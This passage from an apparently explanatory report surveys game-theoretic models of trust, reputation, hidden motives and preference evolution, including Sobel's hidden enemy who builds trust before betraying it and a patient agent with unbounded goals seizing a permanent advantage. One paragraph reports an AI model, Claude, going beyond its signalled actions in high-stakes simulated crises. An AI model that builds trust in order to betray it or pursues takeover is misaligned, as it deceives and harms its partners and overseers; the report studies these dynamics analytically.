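g ≤ δ(R − P)/(1 − δ).

With R − P = 2 and δ = 0.99, the player turns down any gain of up to 198 points. That is 99 times the ordinary temptation in this game, and the limit grows without bound as δ approaches 1.

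Now suppose that the betrayal brings M points in every later round. A business partner might copy a trade secret, for example, or a minority shareholder might trick the others out of control of a company. The player now betrays if

g + δ(M − R)/(1 − δ) > 0.

As δ approaches 1, the second term outweighs any fixed g, whether g is a gain or a cost. A patient enough agent therefore betrays whenever M exceeds R, however small the difference and however high the initial cost. Suppose that a takeover would give the player 4 points a round instead of 3 but would cost something at the start:

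| Discount factor δ | Largest one-off gain the player turns down | Most the player would pay for the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 198 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 1,998 | 999 |

If a player must give up 50 points to carry out the takeover, the players with δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 don't do it, but the two more patient players do. Patience makes players less tempted to betray their partners for a one-off gain but more tempted to do so for a permanent one.

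The distinction is less clear in practice, because an agent can often turn a one-off gain into a lasting one by investing it. If money earns 1 per cent a round, a theft of 300 points brings in 3 points a round from then on, which is more than the 2 points a round the thief loses by giving up cooperation. A player with δ = 0.999 would refuse the 300 points if they had to be spent at once, but will steal them if they can be invested. With investment, any theft of more than 200 points leaves the player better off, however patient the player is.

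This changes what partners should infer from good conduct. In Lie-Panis and André's model, a record of honesty is evidence that an agent is patient, and patient agents are more trustworthy. But if the agent might one day be able to secure a permanent gain at its partners' expense, the same record should make them wary, unless they have reason to think it also has scruples.

Whether scruples prevent betrayal also depends on what kind they are. Suppose that breaking a promise feels bad enough to subtract 100 points from a rule-keeper's total, once. With δ = 0.99, getting 5 points a round instead of 3 is worth 198 points, so the rule-keeper will break the promise. A smaller discomfort that never goes away offers better protection. If living with the betrayal takes away 3 points in every round, the rule-keeper gets only 2 points a round instead of the 3 from cooperating, and betrayal isn't worthwhile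 however patient the rule-keeper is. A rule-keeper who treats the promise as a side constraint, or who refuses to do such calculations at all, will also keep it.

### What an unbounded goal adds

Suppose that a very patient agent gets 3 points a round from cooperation. Trying to seize a lasting advantage would get it M points a round on success and nothing ever again on failure. It will try if the chance of success, multiplied by M, is greater than 3. That chance must be more than 60 per cent if M is 5, more than 3 per cent if M is 100, and more than three in a million if M is 1,000,000.

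This assumes an unbounded goal, so that a million points really are worth 200,000 times as much as five. Suppose instead that the agent has all it wants at 4 points a round. A prize of a million is then worth only 4 to it, and it needs a chance of more than 75 per cent, whatever the size of the prize. An agent that has enough at 3 points has nothing to gain from the attempt at all. (It might still betray its partners if it feared losing the 3 points it already has, so a bounded goal doesn't make an agent safe.)

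A bounded goal limits how much an agent can gain from any betrayal. If the goal is unbounded, partners who have calculated that the agent would turn down every temptation they can think of still have to worry about larger ones. A couple saving for a grandchild's education may plan as far ahead as an empire-builder, but a partner can estimate the most the couple could gain from a betrayal.

### Building up trust in order to spend it

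An agent that expects a large temptation may behave well until it comes. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. That person can show reliability only through conduct, so they benefit from building a reputation by giving accurate information or useful services. Even a hidden enemy therefore has a reason to behave like a friend, until the stakes are high enough to make betrayal worth the loss of that reputation.

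An example with invented figures shows why this is hard to prevent. An adviser is either a friend, who is always truthful, or an enemy, who gains whatever the client loses. The client thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the adviser is a friend. The stake is 1 point a week for nine weeks, then 50 points in the tenth. An enemy who lies in the first week gains 1 point, is found out, and loses the chance to win 50, so every enemy tells the truth for nine weeks. Friends do the same, so the client learns nothing from the perfect record and still puts the chance at 80 per cent in the tenth week. Following the advice is then worth 30 points on average (0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50), so a sensible client follows it, and one client in five loses 50 points.

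Good conduct is evidence about motives only if some agents with bad motives would have acted differently. Nine weeks of truthfulness with 1 point at stake are weaker evidence than one truthful answer with 50 at stake. But the client did receive nine weeks of good advice, and Sobel sees the theory as explaining how long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts.

Economists have found similar patterns in other settings. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) say that agents in such models usually build trust early, then destroy it by exploiting it. In their own model, the target knows that a spy is an adversary, but not whether the spy has a secret source of information. The spy waits a while before acting on what it learns, to seem ignorant so that the target acts more openly.

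*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a related pattern in simulated nuclear crises played out by AI models. When the stakes were low, Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, did what it had signalled 84 per cent of the time. When they were high, it went further than it had signalled 60 to 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents could not dismiss its signals, because it had so often acted on them before. Sobel's hidden enemy behaves similarly, but the percentages alone don't show that Claude was reliable early on in order to mislead its opponents later. The higher stakes may have led it to change its mind.

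### Why reputations fade when others cannot see clearly

The enemy in the example can lie only once, because everyone can tell afterwards that it lied. Often, though, people can't tell whether an agent cheated. For example, a restaurant's reviews don't always reflect how carefully it cooked. Suppose 80 per cent of reviews are good when the cooking was careful and 20 per cent when it was careless.

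A restaurant known to be a maximiser can now average at most about 1.67 points a night, however patient it is, according to the formula Cripps and colleagues give for this game. A known rule-keeper, which always cooks carefully, would average 2. Customers can motivate a maximiser only by ordering less after bad reviews. But one careful meal in five gets a bad review anyway, so the restaurant sometimes loses business even when it has cooked carefully. Customers of a known rule-keeper can ignore the occasional bad review. If everyone could see the cooking, a patient maximiser could also average 2.

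A maximiser can do better if customers think it may be a rule-keeper. Fudenberg and Levine later extended their result to cases where customers observe conduct imperfectly, so a patient restaurant can still expect an average of nearly 2 points. But Cripps and colleagues prove that this reputation cannot last, because a maximiser's partners will eventually become almost certain that it is not a rule-keeper.

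This happens because the reputation is so strong. Suppose that customers are 99.9 per cent sure that the owner is a rule-keeper, and think that a maximiser would be careless one night in ten. A bad review lowers their confidence only to about 99.87 per cent. Carelessness saves the restaurant 1 point and loses it almost no customers, so it is careless now and then. Each lapse does no harm alone, but bad reviews gradually add up to more than a rule-keeper would get. If the restaurant is careless one night in ten, then after roughly 650 nights of reviews customers will think the owner is as likely to be a maximiser as a rule-keeper.

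The maximiser can still do well overall despite this. An agent with a discount factor below 1 gets most of what it values in the early rounds, when its reputation is still good. Its later partners lose out, and Cripps and colleagues point out that partners may care a great deal about whether they come early or late.

An opportunist can go on deceiving others for a long time if its information is very noisy. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to financial insiders and market gurus, whose private information is sometimes wrong. Since an honest guru also makes mistakes, investors can't be sure that a false forecast was a lie, so a dishonest guru can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

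An agent can build trust and betray it repeatedly if its partners have short memories. Wolitzky describes a model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz in which partners can see only an agent's recent conduct. Their trust grows with the time since its last known betrayal, and once its visible record is clean, the agent betrays them again. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) considers a similar policy with two thresholds. The sender of messages tells the truth until trust reaches the upper threshold, deceives until trust falls below the lower one, and then returns to telling the truth to rebuild it.

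Reputations can also last if partners always have some new reason for doubt. If there is a small chance each night that the restaurant has changed hands, even one bad review always damages a good reputation, so a patient maximiser has to keep earning it.

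## What changes when others can partly see why an agent cooperates?

So far, this report has assumed that partners judge an agent only by its record, which doesn't show whether a maximiser will defect once the temptation is large enough. People can usually also notice signs such as hesitation, odd questions or a blush, which sometimes reveal why someone is cooperating. A maximiser may then lose partners even for a one-off dealing.

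A philosopher, an economist and a group of game theorists have each modelled this, and they make different assumptions about what partners can see.

### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tries to show that people with no concern for one another would still have reason to accept moral limits on what they do. He starts from the prisoner's dilemma.

Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever benefits it most, given what it expects others to do. A constrained maximiser does its part in a joint plan if the plan is fair and it expects to do better that way than if everyone acted separately. It therefore refuses to cooperate with anyone it takes to be a straightforward maximiser. But once it has a suitable partner, it keeps its side of the bargain even if cheating would bring more and nobody would find out.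 In Kreps's trust game, if the first player trusts a constrained maximiser, the constrained maximiser takes $10 rather than $15, even though the first player can no longer change anything.

Despite its name, then, a constrained maximiser is a rule-keeper. It may care only about money, but its rule is to keep fair bargains with others who would keep them. Gauthier measures what each side gives up as a share of the most it could have gained. He considers a bargain fair when the larger of these shares is as small as possible. Suppose one firm could gain at most $10 million from a joint project and another at most $4 million, and they can divide the gains in any proportion between these extremes. The fair bargain gives them $5 million and $2 million, so each gives up half.

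To see when constraint benefits an agent, suppose that agents meet once, in random pairs. On a scale from 0 for being exploited to 1 for exploiting a partner, mutual cooperation brings u″ and no cooperation brings a smaller amount, u′. A share r of the agents are constrained. When two constrained agents meet, they recognise each other and therefore cooperate with probability p. When a constrained agent meets a straightforward one, the straightforward agent exploits it with probability q. In all other cases, neither cooperates and both get u′.

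A constrained agent therefore expects

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

The middle term is its gain from cooperating with its own kind, and the last is its loss to exploiters. A straightforward maximiser gains only when it exploits a constrained agent, so it expects

u′ + rq(1 − u′).

Subtracting u′ from both and dividing by rq(u″ − u′) shows that constraint pays when

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

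If u′ is 1/3 and u″ is 2/3, the right-hand side is 1 + 1/r, which equals 3 when half the agents are constrained. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, p/q is 4, which is above 3, and constrained agents average 0.43 while straightforward ones average 0.40. If q rises to 0.4, p/q falls to 2, which is below 3, and constrained agents average 0.40 while straightforward ones average 0.47.

These ratios are easier to grasp as rates of accuracy. Suppose that a constrained agent judges any stranger correctly with probability a, and that two agents' judgements of each other are independent. Then p is a², because both must judge correctly, and q is 1 − a. With the same payoffs, constraint pays above these levels:

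| Share of agents who are constrained | p/q must exceed | Accuracy must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 74% |
| 50% | 3 | 79% |
| 10% | 11 | 92% |
| 1% | 101 | 99% |

Others therefore need to read motives much better than chance. They have to judge correctly about 73 per cent of the time even where nearly everyone is constrained, and almost always where constrained agents are rare, because there they meet so many exploiters for each partner they find.

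### Objections to Gauthier

Agents attract partners by appearing constrained, so a self-interested agent would do best to appear constrained and then cheat. If straightforward maximisers could imitate constrained agents perfectly, constrained agents would trust them as often as they trust each other. Then q would equal p and the ratio would be 1, which is never enough, because exploiting a partner always brings more than cooperating. Gauthier replies that people are translucent, meaning that others can see their dispositions imperfectly but better than by guessing. He adds that constrained agents have good reason to become better at detecting cheats. People who know each other may well be translucent, but rational agents in general need not be.

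Critics also object that a disposition can be worth having even if acting on it is irrational. For example, once the first player in Kreps's game has trusted the second, honesty costs the second player $5 and brings them no gain. Gauthier thinks that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit's view suggests otherwise, since he holds that a disposition can be right to have under a theory even if the acts it leads to are wrong under that theory. But this dispute is about what to call rational, and an agent still benefits from being recognised as constrained, whoever is right.

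Two constrained agents can also face the same circular problem as Ada and Ben. If each will cooperate only if it expects the other to, both can refuse and still be acting in character. Recognising the other's disposition may therefore not be enough, and each may also need to know what the other expects.

Finally, an agent choosing its disposition for its own benefit would probably not choose Gauthier's. Gauthier's constrained maximiser deals honestly with people who cooperate with everyone, however badly others treat them. An agent that cheated those people and dealt honestly only with more careful partners would do better. Such an agent would also have no reason to restrain itself towards anyone too weak to help or harm it. Gauthier's argument therefore supports only as much honesty as partners can insist on, which leaves out many people whom ordinary morality protects.

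### Frank's conscience model

Gauthier says little about how agents recognise each other. The economist Robert Frank suggested that emotions reveal what an agent is like. In the abstract of *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), Frank writes that a blush may expose a lie, but that where trust matters "there can be great advantage in being known to be a blusher".

Frank's argument builds on a case from the economist Thomas Schelling. A kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his hostage, who promises not to go to the police. Both know that the hostage will have no reason to keep the promise once free, so the kidnapper kills him. Schelling's solution was for the hostage to confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, who could then reveal it if the hostage talked. A conscience would also save the hostage if it made breaking the promise unbearable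 and the kidnapper could see this.

It would be no use for the hostage to say that he had a conscience, because anyone can say that. Frank relies instead on signs that people find hard to control, such as the tone of their voice, their expression and the movement of their eyes. In his model, honest people never cheat a partner, and dishonest people always do when nobody can punish them. They meet in pairs, once, and choose between a full partnership, which requires trust, and a limited one, which doesn't. Uno (鵜野, 2021), in *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか*, a Japanese review of the paper, works through the model with these payoffs:

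| | Points |
|---|---|
| Cheating an honest partner | 4 |
| Full partnership between two honest people | 3 |
| Limited partnership, or two cheats together | 2 |
| Honest person with a dishonest partner | 1 |

Each person also gives off a signal, a number that sums up how trustworthy they seem. In Uno's example, honest people's signals range from 1 to 5 and cluster around 3. Dishonest people's range from 0 to 4 and cluster around 2. Anyone above 4 is certainly honest and anyone below 1 is certainly dishonest, but between these values an observer can only estimate. If h is the share of honest people in the population, the chance that someone with signal S is honest is

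hf_H(S)/[hf_H(S) + (1 − h)f_D(S)],

where f_H and f_D give the frequency of that signal among honest and dishonest people. A signal of 3 means a 44 per cent chance of honesty if 30 per cent of people are honest, and an 81 per cent chance if 70 per cent are.

An honest person gets 3 points from a full partnership if the partner is honest and 1 if not, while a limited partnership always gives 2. They should therefore choose the full partnership only if the partner is at least 50 per cent likely to be honest. Everyone wants a partner with a high signal of honesty, so the people with the highest signals pair up with each other, then those with the next highest, and so on. A high signal therefore helps both honest and dishonest people get a better partner.

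If almost nobody is honest, only people with signals above 4 can safely trust each other. About 14 per cent of honest people have such signals and get 3 points, while everyone else gets 2, so honest people average 2.14 and dishonest people average 2. If almost everyone is honest, anyone with a signal above 1 can find a trusting partner. About 86 per cent of dishonest people then get 4 points, so dishonest people average 3.7, while honest people average 3.

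Each type therefore does better when it is rare. If the more successful type becomes more common, the population settles at a mixture, which with these numbers is roughly 60 per cent honest. (Which motives spread over the generations depends on more than signals.) At that point honest and dishonest people each get about 2.4 points. So in Frank's model, visible motives prevent the dishonest from taking over but don't leave them worse off than the honest. Because so many people have ambiguous signals, both types end up closer to the 2 points they would get if nobody trusted anyone than to the 3 that two honest partners each get.

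### What it costs to check

Frank also considers what happens if reading someone's signal takes effort, equivalent to losing a quarter of a point. When honesty is rare, honest people with very high signals still check, since 2.75 points is better than 2. But if more than 87.5 per cent of people are honest, trusting a stranger at random brings an honest person more than 2.75 points on average, so nobody checks. Dishonest people then get one point more than honest ones, and their numbers grow until checking becomes worthwhile again. Checking therefore can't eliminate dishonest people, because people stop doing it when dishonesty becomes rare.

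The effort of checking also makes the stable share of honest people slightly larger. People become choosier about whom they fully partner with, which excludes more of the dishonest, whose signals are lower on average. Uno mentions a similar balance between two butterflies. Monarchs store poison and have distinctive wings that warn off predators, while viceroys copy the wings without storing the poison. The copy isn't perfect, but telling the two apart would take a predator too much effort.

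According to *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013), higher stakes lead targets, under some conditions, to put more effort into detecting impostors, so fewer impostors try to pass and fewer succeed. This would partly offset the danger in Sobel's model, where a hidden enemy waits for the most valuable occasion to strike, but only if closer inspection can still reveal something.

### How far to trust emotional signals

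Frank's model depends heavily on the few people whose signals no dishonest person can match. Suppose instead that even the most convincing face is only ten times as common among honest people as among dishonest ones. If fewer than one person in eleven is honest, someone with such a face is still more likely to be dishonest than honest. No honest person will then risk a full partnership, so everyone gets 2 points and having a conscience brings no advantage. Honest people could therefore persist once they were common enough, but they could not spread while they were rare. Rare constrained agents face the same problem in Gauthier's model.

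Emotional signals may also become unreliable. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes a possible arms race, in which people evolve to get better at both reading and manipulating others. The two abilities might keep pace, or one might gain an advantage. A blush is useful as a signal only as long as people can't blush at will. A signal that people deliberately sacrifice something to send can be reliable for a different reason. It works if honest senders gain more from it than liars do, after subtracting what they sacrifice (Quillien 2020).

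In *Emotions as strategic signals* (2004), Don Ross and Paul Dumouchel object to Frank's account of what emotions do. They argue that emotions can commit people in assurance games but not in prisoner's dilemmas. In an assurance game, each player prefers to cooperate if the other does. Suppose that guilt takes 3 points from anyone who betrays a cooperating partner in the prisoner's dilemma used earlier. Betrayal then brings 2 points and cooperation 3, so a player who would feel guilty no longer wants to betray a cooperator. Two such players are now in an assurance game and need only confidence in each other to cooperate. On this view, emotions help people settle which game they are playing. Partners still need to see whether the other side feels this way, so the practical difference from Frank's view is small.

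Frank's paper drew a comment from Joseph Harrington in 1989 and a reply from Frank the same year. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The Evolution of Morality and the Role of Commitment*, write that his idea has played a surprisingly modest role in later debate. They defend it, arguing that although behaving unselfishly is a sacrifice, being committed to doing so can benefit you because it changes how others behave towards you. This works without repeated dealings, provided that others know who is committed. They add that even people who meet often may have very few chances to do each other a large favour or injury, so a record of small favours may not be enough to keep them honest when it matters most.

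People may also concede more to an agent because they can see its unkind motives. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. A second player known to care only about money will accept $1, so the first player offers $1. A second player known to reject anything below $4 out of anger gets $4. This refusal is a process concern, and it benefits the second player because the first can foresee it, but it only moves money from one player to the other. Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that commitment can therefore explain vengefulness as well as honesty, and that it can evolve even when it harms the common good. In such a game, visible motives put a maximiser at a disadvantage because others know it will accept a low offer, not because they distrust it.

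### The envelope game

Partners may find it easier to see whether an agent is calculating than to see what it feels. If a colleague asks you to proofread a paper, agreeing at once makes a better impression than asking how many pages it has. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) give this example in *Cooperate without looking*. They designed the envelope game to explain why people trust those who help without first working out how much they would have to give up.

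Suppose that Dora stores Evan's goods in her warehouse. Every month she could sell them and keep the money. A sealed envelope contains the current price, which is usually low but occasionally very high. Each month goes as follows:

1. Dora opens the envelope or leaves it sealed.
2. She keeps the goods safe or sells them.
3. Evan, who has seen both choices, ends the arrangement or continues it.

If Evan continues, there is another month with probability w. When Dora keeps the goods safe, she gets a points and Evan gets b. When she sells them, she gets c_l if the price is low or c_h if it is high, and Evan gets d, which is negative. Selling always brings her more that month than keeping the goods safe. Let λ be the chance of a low price, which Hoffman and colleagues assume is more than one half. They also assume that

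λb + (1 − λ)d < 0,

so Evan would rather not deal with someone who is honest only when the price is low.

If Dora never looks and never sells, she can expect a/(1 − w) points in total. Suppose that Evan will leave as soon as she looks. If she is going to lose him anyway, she might as well sell, whatever the price turns out to be. Cooperating without looking is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing their own conduct alone, if

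a/(1 − w) ≥ λc_l + (1 − λ)c_h.

Now suppose that Evan lets her look and leaves only if she sells. Dora can then wait for a high price, so she will remain honest only if the relationship is worth more than the largest temptation:

a/(1 − w) ≥ c_h.

When the value of the relationship lies between the average temptation and the largest one, Dora can be trusted if she doesn't look but not if she does. (Total distrust, where she always sells and he always leaves, is an equilibrium as well.)

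For example, let a and b be 1, c_l 2, c_h 40 and d −20, with a 90 per cent chance of a low price and a 90 per cent chance of another month. The relationship is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points to Dora. The average temptation is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 5.8 points, and the largest is 40. Evan's condition also holds, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1. Their expected totals, with Dora's first, are:

| What Dora does | Evan leaves if she looks | Evan leaves only if she sells |
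|---|---|---|
| Never looks, never sells | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Looks, never sells | 1, 1 | 10, 10 |
| Looks, sells only at a high price | 4.9, −1.1 | 25.8, −5.8 |
| Always sells | 5.8, −20 | 5.8, −20 |

If Evan tolerates looking, Dora does best to look and wait for a high price, which makes her 25.8 points and loses him 5.8. If he leaves as soon as she looks, she does best never to look, and each gets 10. The most a calculating Dora can then get is 5.8, by selling the goods in the first month.

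With these payoffs, not looking can sustain cooperation once the chance of another month reaches about 83 per cent. Above 97.5 per cent, the relationship is worth at least 40 points, so Dora has no reason to sell even when she knows the price is high. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that people needn't mind a calculating partner when betrayal isn't very tempting or isn't very harmful. For example, you needn't mind a business partner who calculates if they would lose far more by ending a long relationship than they would gain by cutting you out of one deal.

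Evan would leave an honest Dora just for looking, even though her looking doesn't hurt him in itself. This is because he does better to pay attention to whether she looks if there is even a small chance that she will. Hoffman and colleagues also show by simulation that players who copy successful strategies can arrive at this pattern without working it out.

### Trust without a future

Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, show that not looking can also earn trust in a single dealing. Here Evan sees whether Dora has opened the envelope before he decides whether to leave his goods with her. Honesty must also suit her on most occasions, so the low price now brings her less than storing the goods would. If d_h is what Evan gets when she sells at a high price, she cooperates without looking when

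(c_h − a)/(c_h − c_l) ≤ λ < −d_h/(b − d_h).

Suppose that honest storage brings each of them 3 points, that selling brings Dora 1 point at a low price and 7 at a high one, and that a sale at a high price leaves Evan with −17. The condition then holds if the chance of a low price is at least 67 per cent but less than 85 per cent. Below 67 per cent, Dora would sell even if she had not looked. At 85 per cent or more, high prices are rare enough that Evan would accept the risk even if she had looked. At 80 per cent, if Dora has not looked, she expects only 2.2 points from selling, so she keeps the goods safe and gets 3. If she had looked, Evan would expect to lose 1 point and would take his goods elsewhere.

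Dora doesn't need a long horizon or a conscience to leave the envelope sealed. Hilbe and colleagues assume that she cares only about her own points, and she stays ignorant because she would lose a customer by looking. If she opened the envelope in secret and found a high price, she would sell. Leaving it sealed is a form of commitment, and it works only as long as she can't look without Evan noticing.

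Hoffman and colleagues suggest that people usually avoid looking because it feels wrong, rather than because they have chosen to stay ignorant. They think people learn or evolve this feeling because it makes others trust them. This would explain why friends don't keep count of favours, why suggesting a prenuptial agreement can damage a relationship, and why many people find it shocking even to consider selling a child.

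They also distinguish what a trustworthy agent may calculate from what it may not. Voters want a politician to think carefully about how many people a war would kill, but not about how it would affect the next election. Similarly, a partner has reason to worry when an agent weighs its own gains from betrayal, but not when it weighs the partner's losses. The moral maximiser described earlier weighs both. The charity director considers the supplier's losses, but also checks each month whether the money would save more lives elsewhere. To the supplier, this is just like opening the envelope.

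Refusing to look gives limited protection against very large temptations. If the high price in the first example rose from 40 points to 100, the average temptation would be 11.8, which is more than the relationship is worth, and Dora would sell without looking. Someone who hasn't checked today's price still knows roughly what prices are like and can notice a lasting change. Hoffman and colleagues make this point about love, which they say should survive a passing temptation but may not survive a lasting improvement in someone's prospects, such as unexpected success. A side constraint against selling other people's goods would protect Evan however high the price rose.

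### What partners have to observe

The models require partners to see quite different things:

| Model | What partners must see | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Gauthier | Whether an agent would keep a fair bargain when cheating pays | Maximisers that pass for constrained agents |
| Frank | An involuntary sign that is more common among honest people | Control over the sign, or a high cost of reading it |
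| Envelope game | Whether an agent has checked what it would gain by betrayal | A way to look in secret |

Gauthier's requirement is the most demanding, since a disposition is a fact about what an agent would do in situations that may never arise. But a partner who could see it would be protected in every situation the disposition covers. In Frank's account, partners see only a sign of the disposition. If the sign is ambiguous, they must also know how common honesty is, because a person who shows the sign deserves more trust where more people are honest.

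Evan needs to see much less, only whether Dora opened an envelope. Hoffman and colleagues consider this more realistic than Frank's assumption, which they take to be that people in love today cannot defect tomorrow. Gathering information often leaves traces, such as a delay or a question. But an agent that already knows how much it would give up by cooperating cannot choose not to look, and one that can work this out in its head may leave no trace.

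Partners who watch for calculation can also misjudge motives. They will stay with a maximiser that never looks at what it could gain by betraying them, but may leave a scrupulous person who looks out of curiosity and would never betray them. If Evan could see Dora's conscience, he would have no reason to care whether she looked.

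## Which motives survive when agents compete?

In Frank's model, honest and dishonest people settle into a stable mixture because he assumes that whichever type earns more becomes more common. In 1992, Güth and Yaari introduced a general method based on this assumption, called the indirect evolutionary approach. Agents in these models inherit preferences and choose what they like best, given what they expect others to do. But preferences spread according to the material payoffs they bring, such as money or offspring, regardless of how satisfied the agents are. A shopkeeper who hates lying may be content to lose a sale by telling the truth, but if liars make more sales, they will become more common.

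*What to Maximize if You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2004) describes several ways preferences can spread. Successful agents may have more children who take after them, or more imitators. They may also take part in a larger share of all dealings, as a growing firm does.

An agent that wants only its own material payoff might seem likely to win, since that payoff decides who survives. Such an agent, here called a payoff maximiser, is one kind of maximiser. In the early 1950s, Alchian and Friedman similarly argued that competition drives out firms that don't maximise profits.

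### A preference for honouring trust

Kreps's trust game shows why the expectation can fail. In it, the second player gets $10 for honouring trust, $15 for betraying it and nothing if the first player declines to trust. Suppose that strangers meet in random pairs and take each role half the time. Some of them, the honourers, dislike betrayal enough never to commit it. The rest are payoff maximisers. Both types make the same choices as first players, so only their earnings as second players differ:

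| | Honourer gets | Payoff maximiser gets |
|---|---|---|
| Motives visible | $10 | $0 |
| Motives hidden, more than a third are honourers | $10 | $15 |
| Motives hidden, fewer than a third are honourers | $0 | $0 |

If motives are visible, first players trust only second players who prefer to honour trust. Those second players therefore earn more, however rare they are, and their preference spreads to everyone. Alger and Weibull (2018) report in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* that Güth and Kliemt reached a similar result in 1998.

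If motives are hidden, first players trust everyone or no one. While they trust everyone, payoff maximisers earn more than honourers, whose share falls to a third. After that nobody trusts anyone, so both types earn nothing and neither has an advantage. If a few first players still trust by mistake, payoff maximisers keep gaining until no honourers are left. They are then poorer than the honest population they replaced, because a preference spreads when its holders earn more than their current rivals, even if this eventually leaves everyone worse off.

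### Why visible payoff maximisers lose ground

Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives an example in which two people fish in the same lake. Someone who puts in effort x while the other puts in y gets

(10 − y/2)x − x²

points, so each person's fishing makes the other's less productive. Two payoff maximisers each choose an effort of 4 and get 16 points.

Now suppose one of them is visibly spiteful and counts every point the other gets as half a point lost. The spiteful one fishes harder, at about 4.52. The payoff maximiser foresees this and cuts back to 3.87, because fishing then brings in less. The spiteful one gets 16.02 points and the payoff maximiser 14.98. In a population of payoff maximisers, a rare spiteful newcomer therefore does slightly better than the rest, so spite spreads. With these numbers it stops spreading at about 13 per cent of the population, because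 two spiteful people get only 14.81 points each when they meet.

Heifetz and colleagues prove that in almost every game of this kind, where players can adjust their choices finely and see each other's preferences, some distortion of a player's aims is profitable. A milder form of spite in the fishing game shows why. Someone who counts the other's points at minus one tenth loses 0.011 points by fishing more than is best, but gains 0.054 because the other cuts back. If the spite is half as strong, the loss falls to a quarter, while the gain falls only to a half. A small enough distortion is therefore always worth having. (If a slight distortion in one direction provokes a harmful response, a slight distortion in the opposite direction provokes a helpful one.)

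A distortion that favours the partner can also earn a person more points. Suppose each person's effort makes the other's more productive, so the formula has +y/2 instead of −y/2. Someone who visibly values a partner's points at one tenth of their own works harder, and the partner responds by working harder too. The altruist gets 44.57 points, compared with 44.44 for each of two payoff maximisers. The partner gains even more, but while altruists are rare, few payoff maximisers meet one.

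The winning distortion can also leave the population worse off. Heifetz and colleagues also consider people who overrate what their own efforts bring. In the fishing game, their formula implies that everyone ends up overrating each unit of effort by about half a point, so everyone gets about 15.5 points instead of 16. This happens even if people misjudge each other's overconfidence, as long as the error has a limit.

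These results only weakly support faul_sname's claim. They show that agents who visibly care only about their own payoff lose ground, but spiteful and altruistic agents also care about outcomes, so they can still be maximisers. The proof also doesn't cover choices between a few fixed options. In Kreps's game, for example, a faint dislike of betrayal has no effect, because the second player will still betray unless the dislike outweighs $5.

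Which motives survive also depends on which kinds of agents a model includes. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* points out that some earlier models leave out agents who commit to an action whatever they believe about the other player. When such agents are included, concern for others' payoffs is no longer the only stable outcome. Such a commitment is more like a side constraint than altruism is.

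### Cooperating only with one's own kind

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) studied games with a few fixed options, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and allowed players to have any preferences. They found that if players can see each other's preferences, a population whose members could all do better by acting differently is never stable. Suppose everyone defects and gets 1 point. A newcomer who cooperates only with its own kind also gets 1 point from defectors, but gets 3 whenever it meets another newcomer, so its kind spreads. Game theorists call this the secret handshake.

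However, the newcomer would still defect against a trusting outsider and take 5 points. This is close to the rule Gillen expected agents to learn, which is to be honest towards one's own tribe.

Partner choice should help agents who cooperate with their own kind, since they need not meet by chance. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), a pairing lasts only if no two agents would both do better by leaving their partners for each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, these agents would therefore pair up and get 3 points each time they play, while defectors would be left with each other and get 1 point.

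An occasional clear view of a partner's motives can do more to upset an arrangement like mutual defection than constant vague hints. Dekel and colleagues found that even a rare glimpse of others' preferences can upset such an arrangement if it reveals them fully. But *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) shows that almost uninformative signals, however often players receive them, don't upset any arrangement in which each player would lose by changing alone.

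Agents may also evolve to deceive. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2019) finds that, under mild assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable only if the gain from deviating from it is smaller than the effective cost of deception. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, that gain is 2 points, so mutual cooperation is stable only if the effective cost of deception is more than 2 points.

### Morality that nobody can see

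Alger and Weibull's survey finds that payoff maximisers do prevail, but only when preferences are hidden and the population is large and well mixed, so that people with a rare preference almost never meet each other. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012) also assumes hidden preferences, but has people with the same preferences meet more often than they would by chance.

Let π(x, y) be the material payoff to someone who does x while a partner does y. The people who prevail in their model, whom they call *homo moralis*, maximise

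(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

The first term contains the person's actual payoff. The second contains the payoff they would get if their partner acted as they do, whatever the partner really does, so it is a process concern. The weight they give the second term is κ, a number between 0 and 1. At κ = 0 they maximise their own payoff, and at κ = 1 they do whatever would be best if everyone did it.

The stable value of κ equals what Alger and Weibull call the index of assortativity. This is the probability that someone with a rare preference meets another person who has it, minus the probability that anyone else does. If each child copies the preferences of one parent, chosen at random, then a sibling of someone with a rare preference has an even chance of having copied the same parent, while other people's siblings almost never have the preference. The index for interactions between siblings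 is therefore one half.

Now let siblings play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With these payoffs, Alger and Weibull's formula says that *homo moralis* cooperates with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ) when κ is between one quarter and two thirds. It never cooperates below that range and always does above it. At κ = ½ the probability is two thirds. Suppose that nearly everyone behaves this way and a rare newcomer appears, who meets its own kind half the time:

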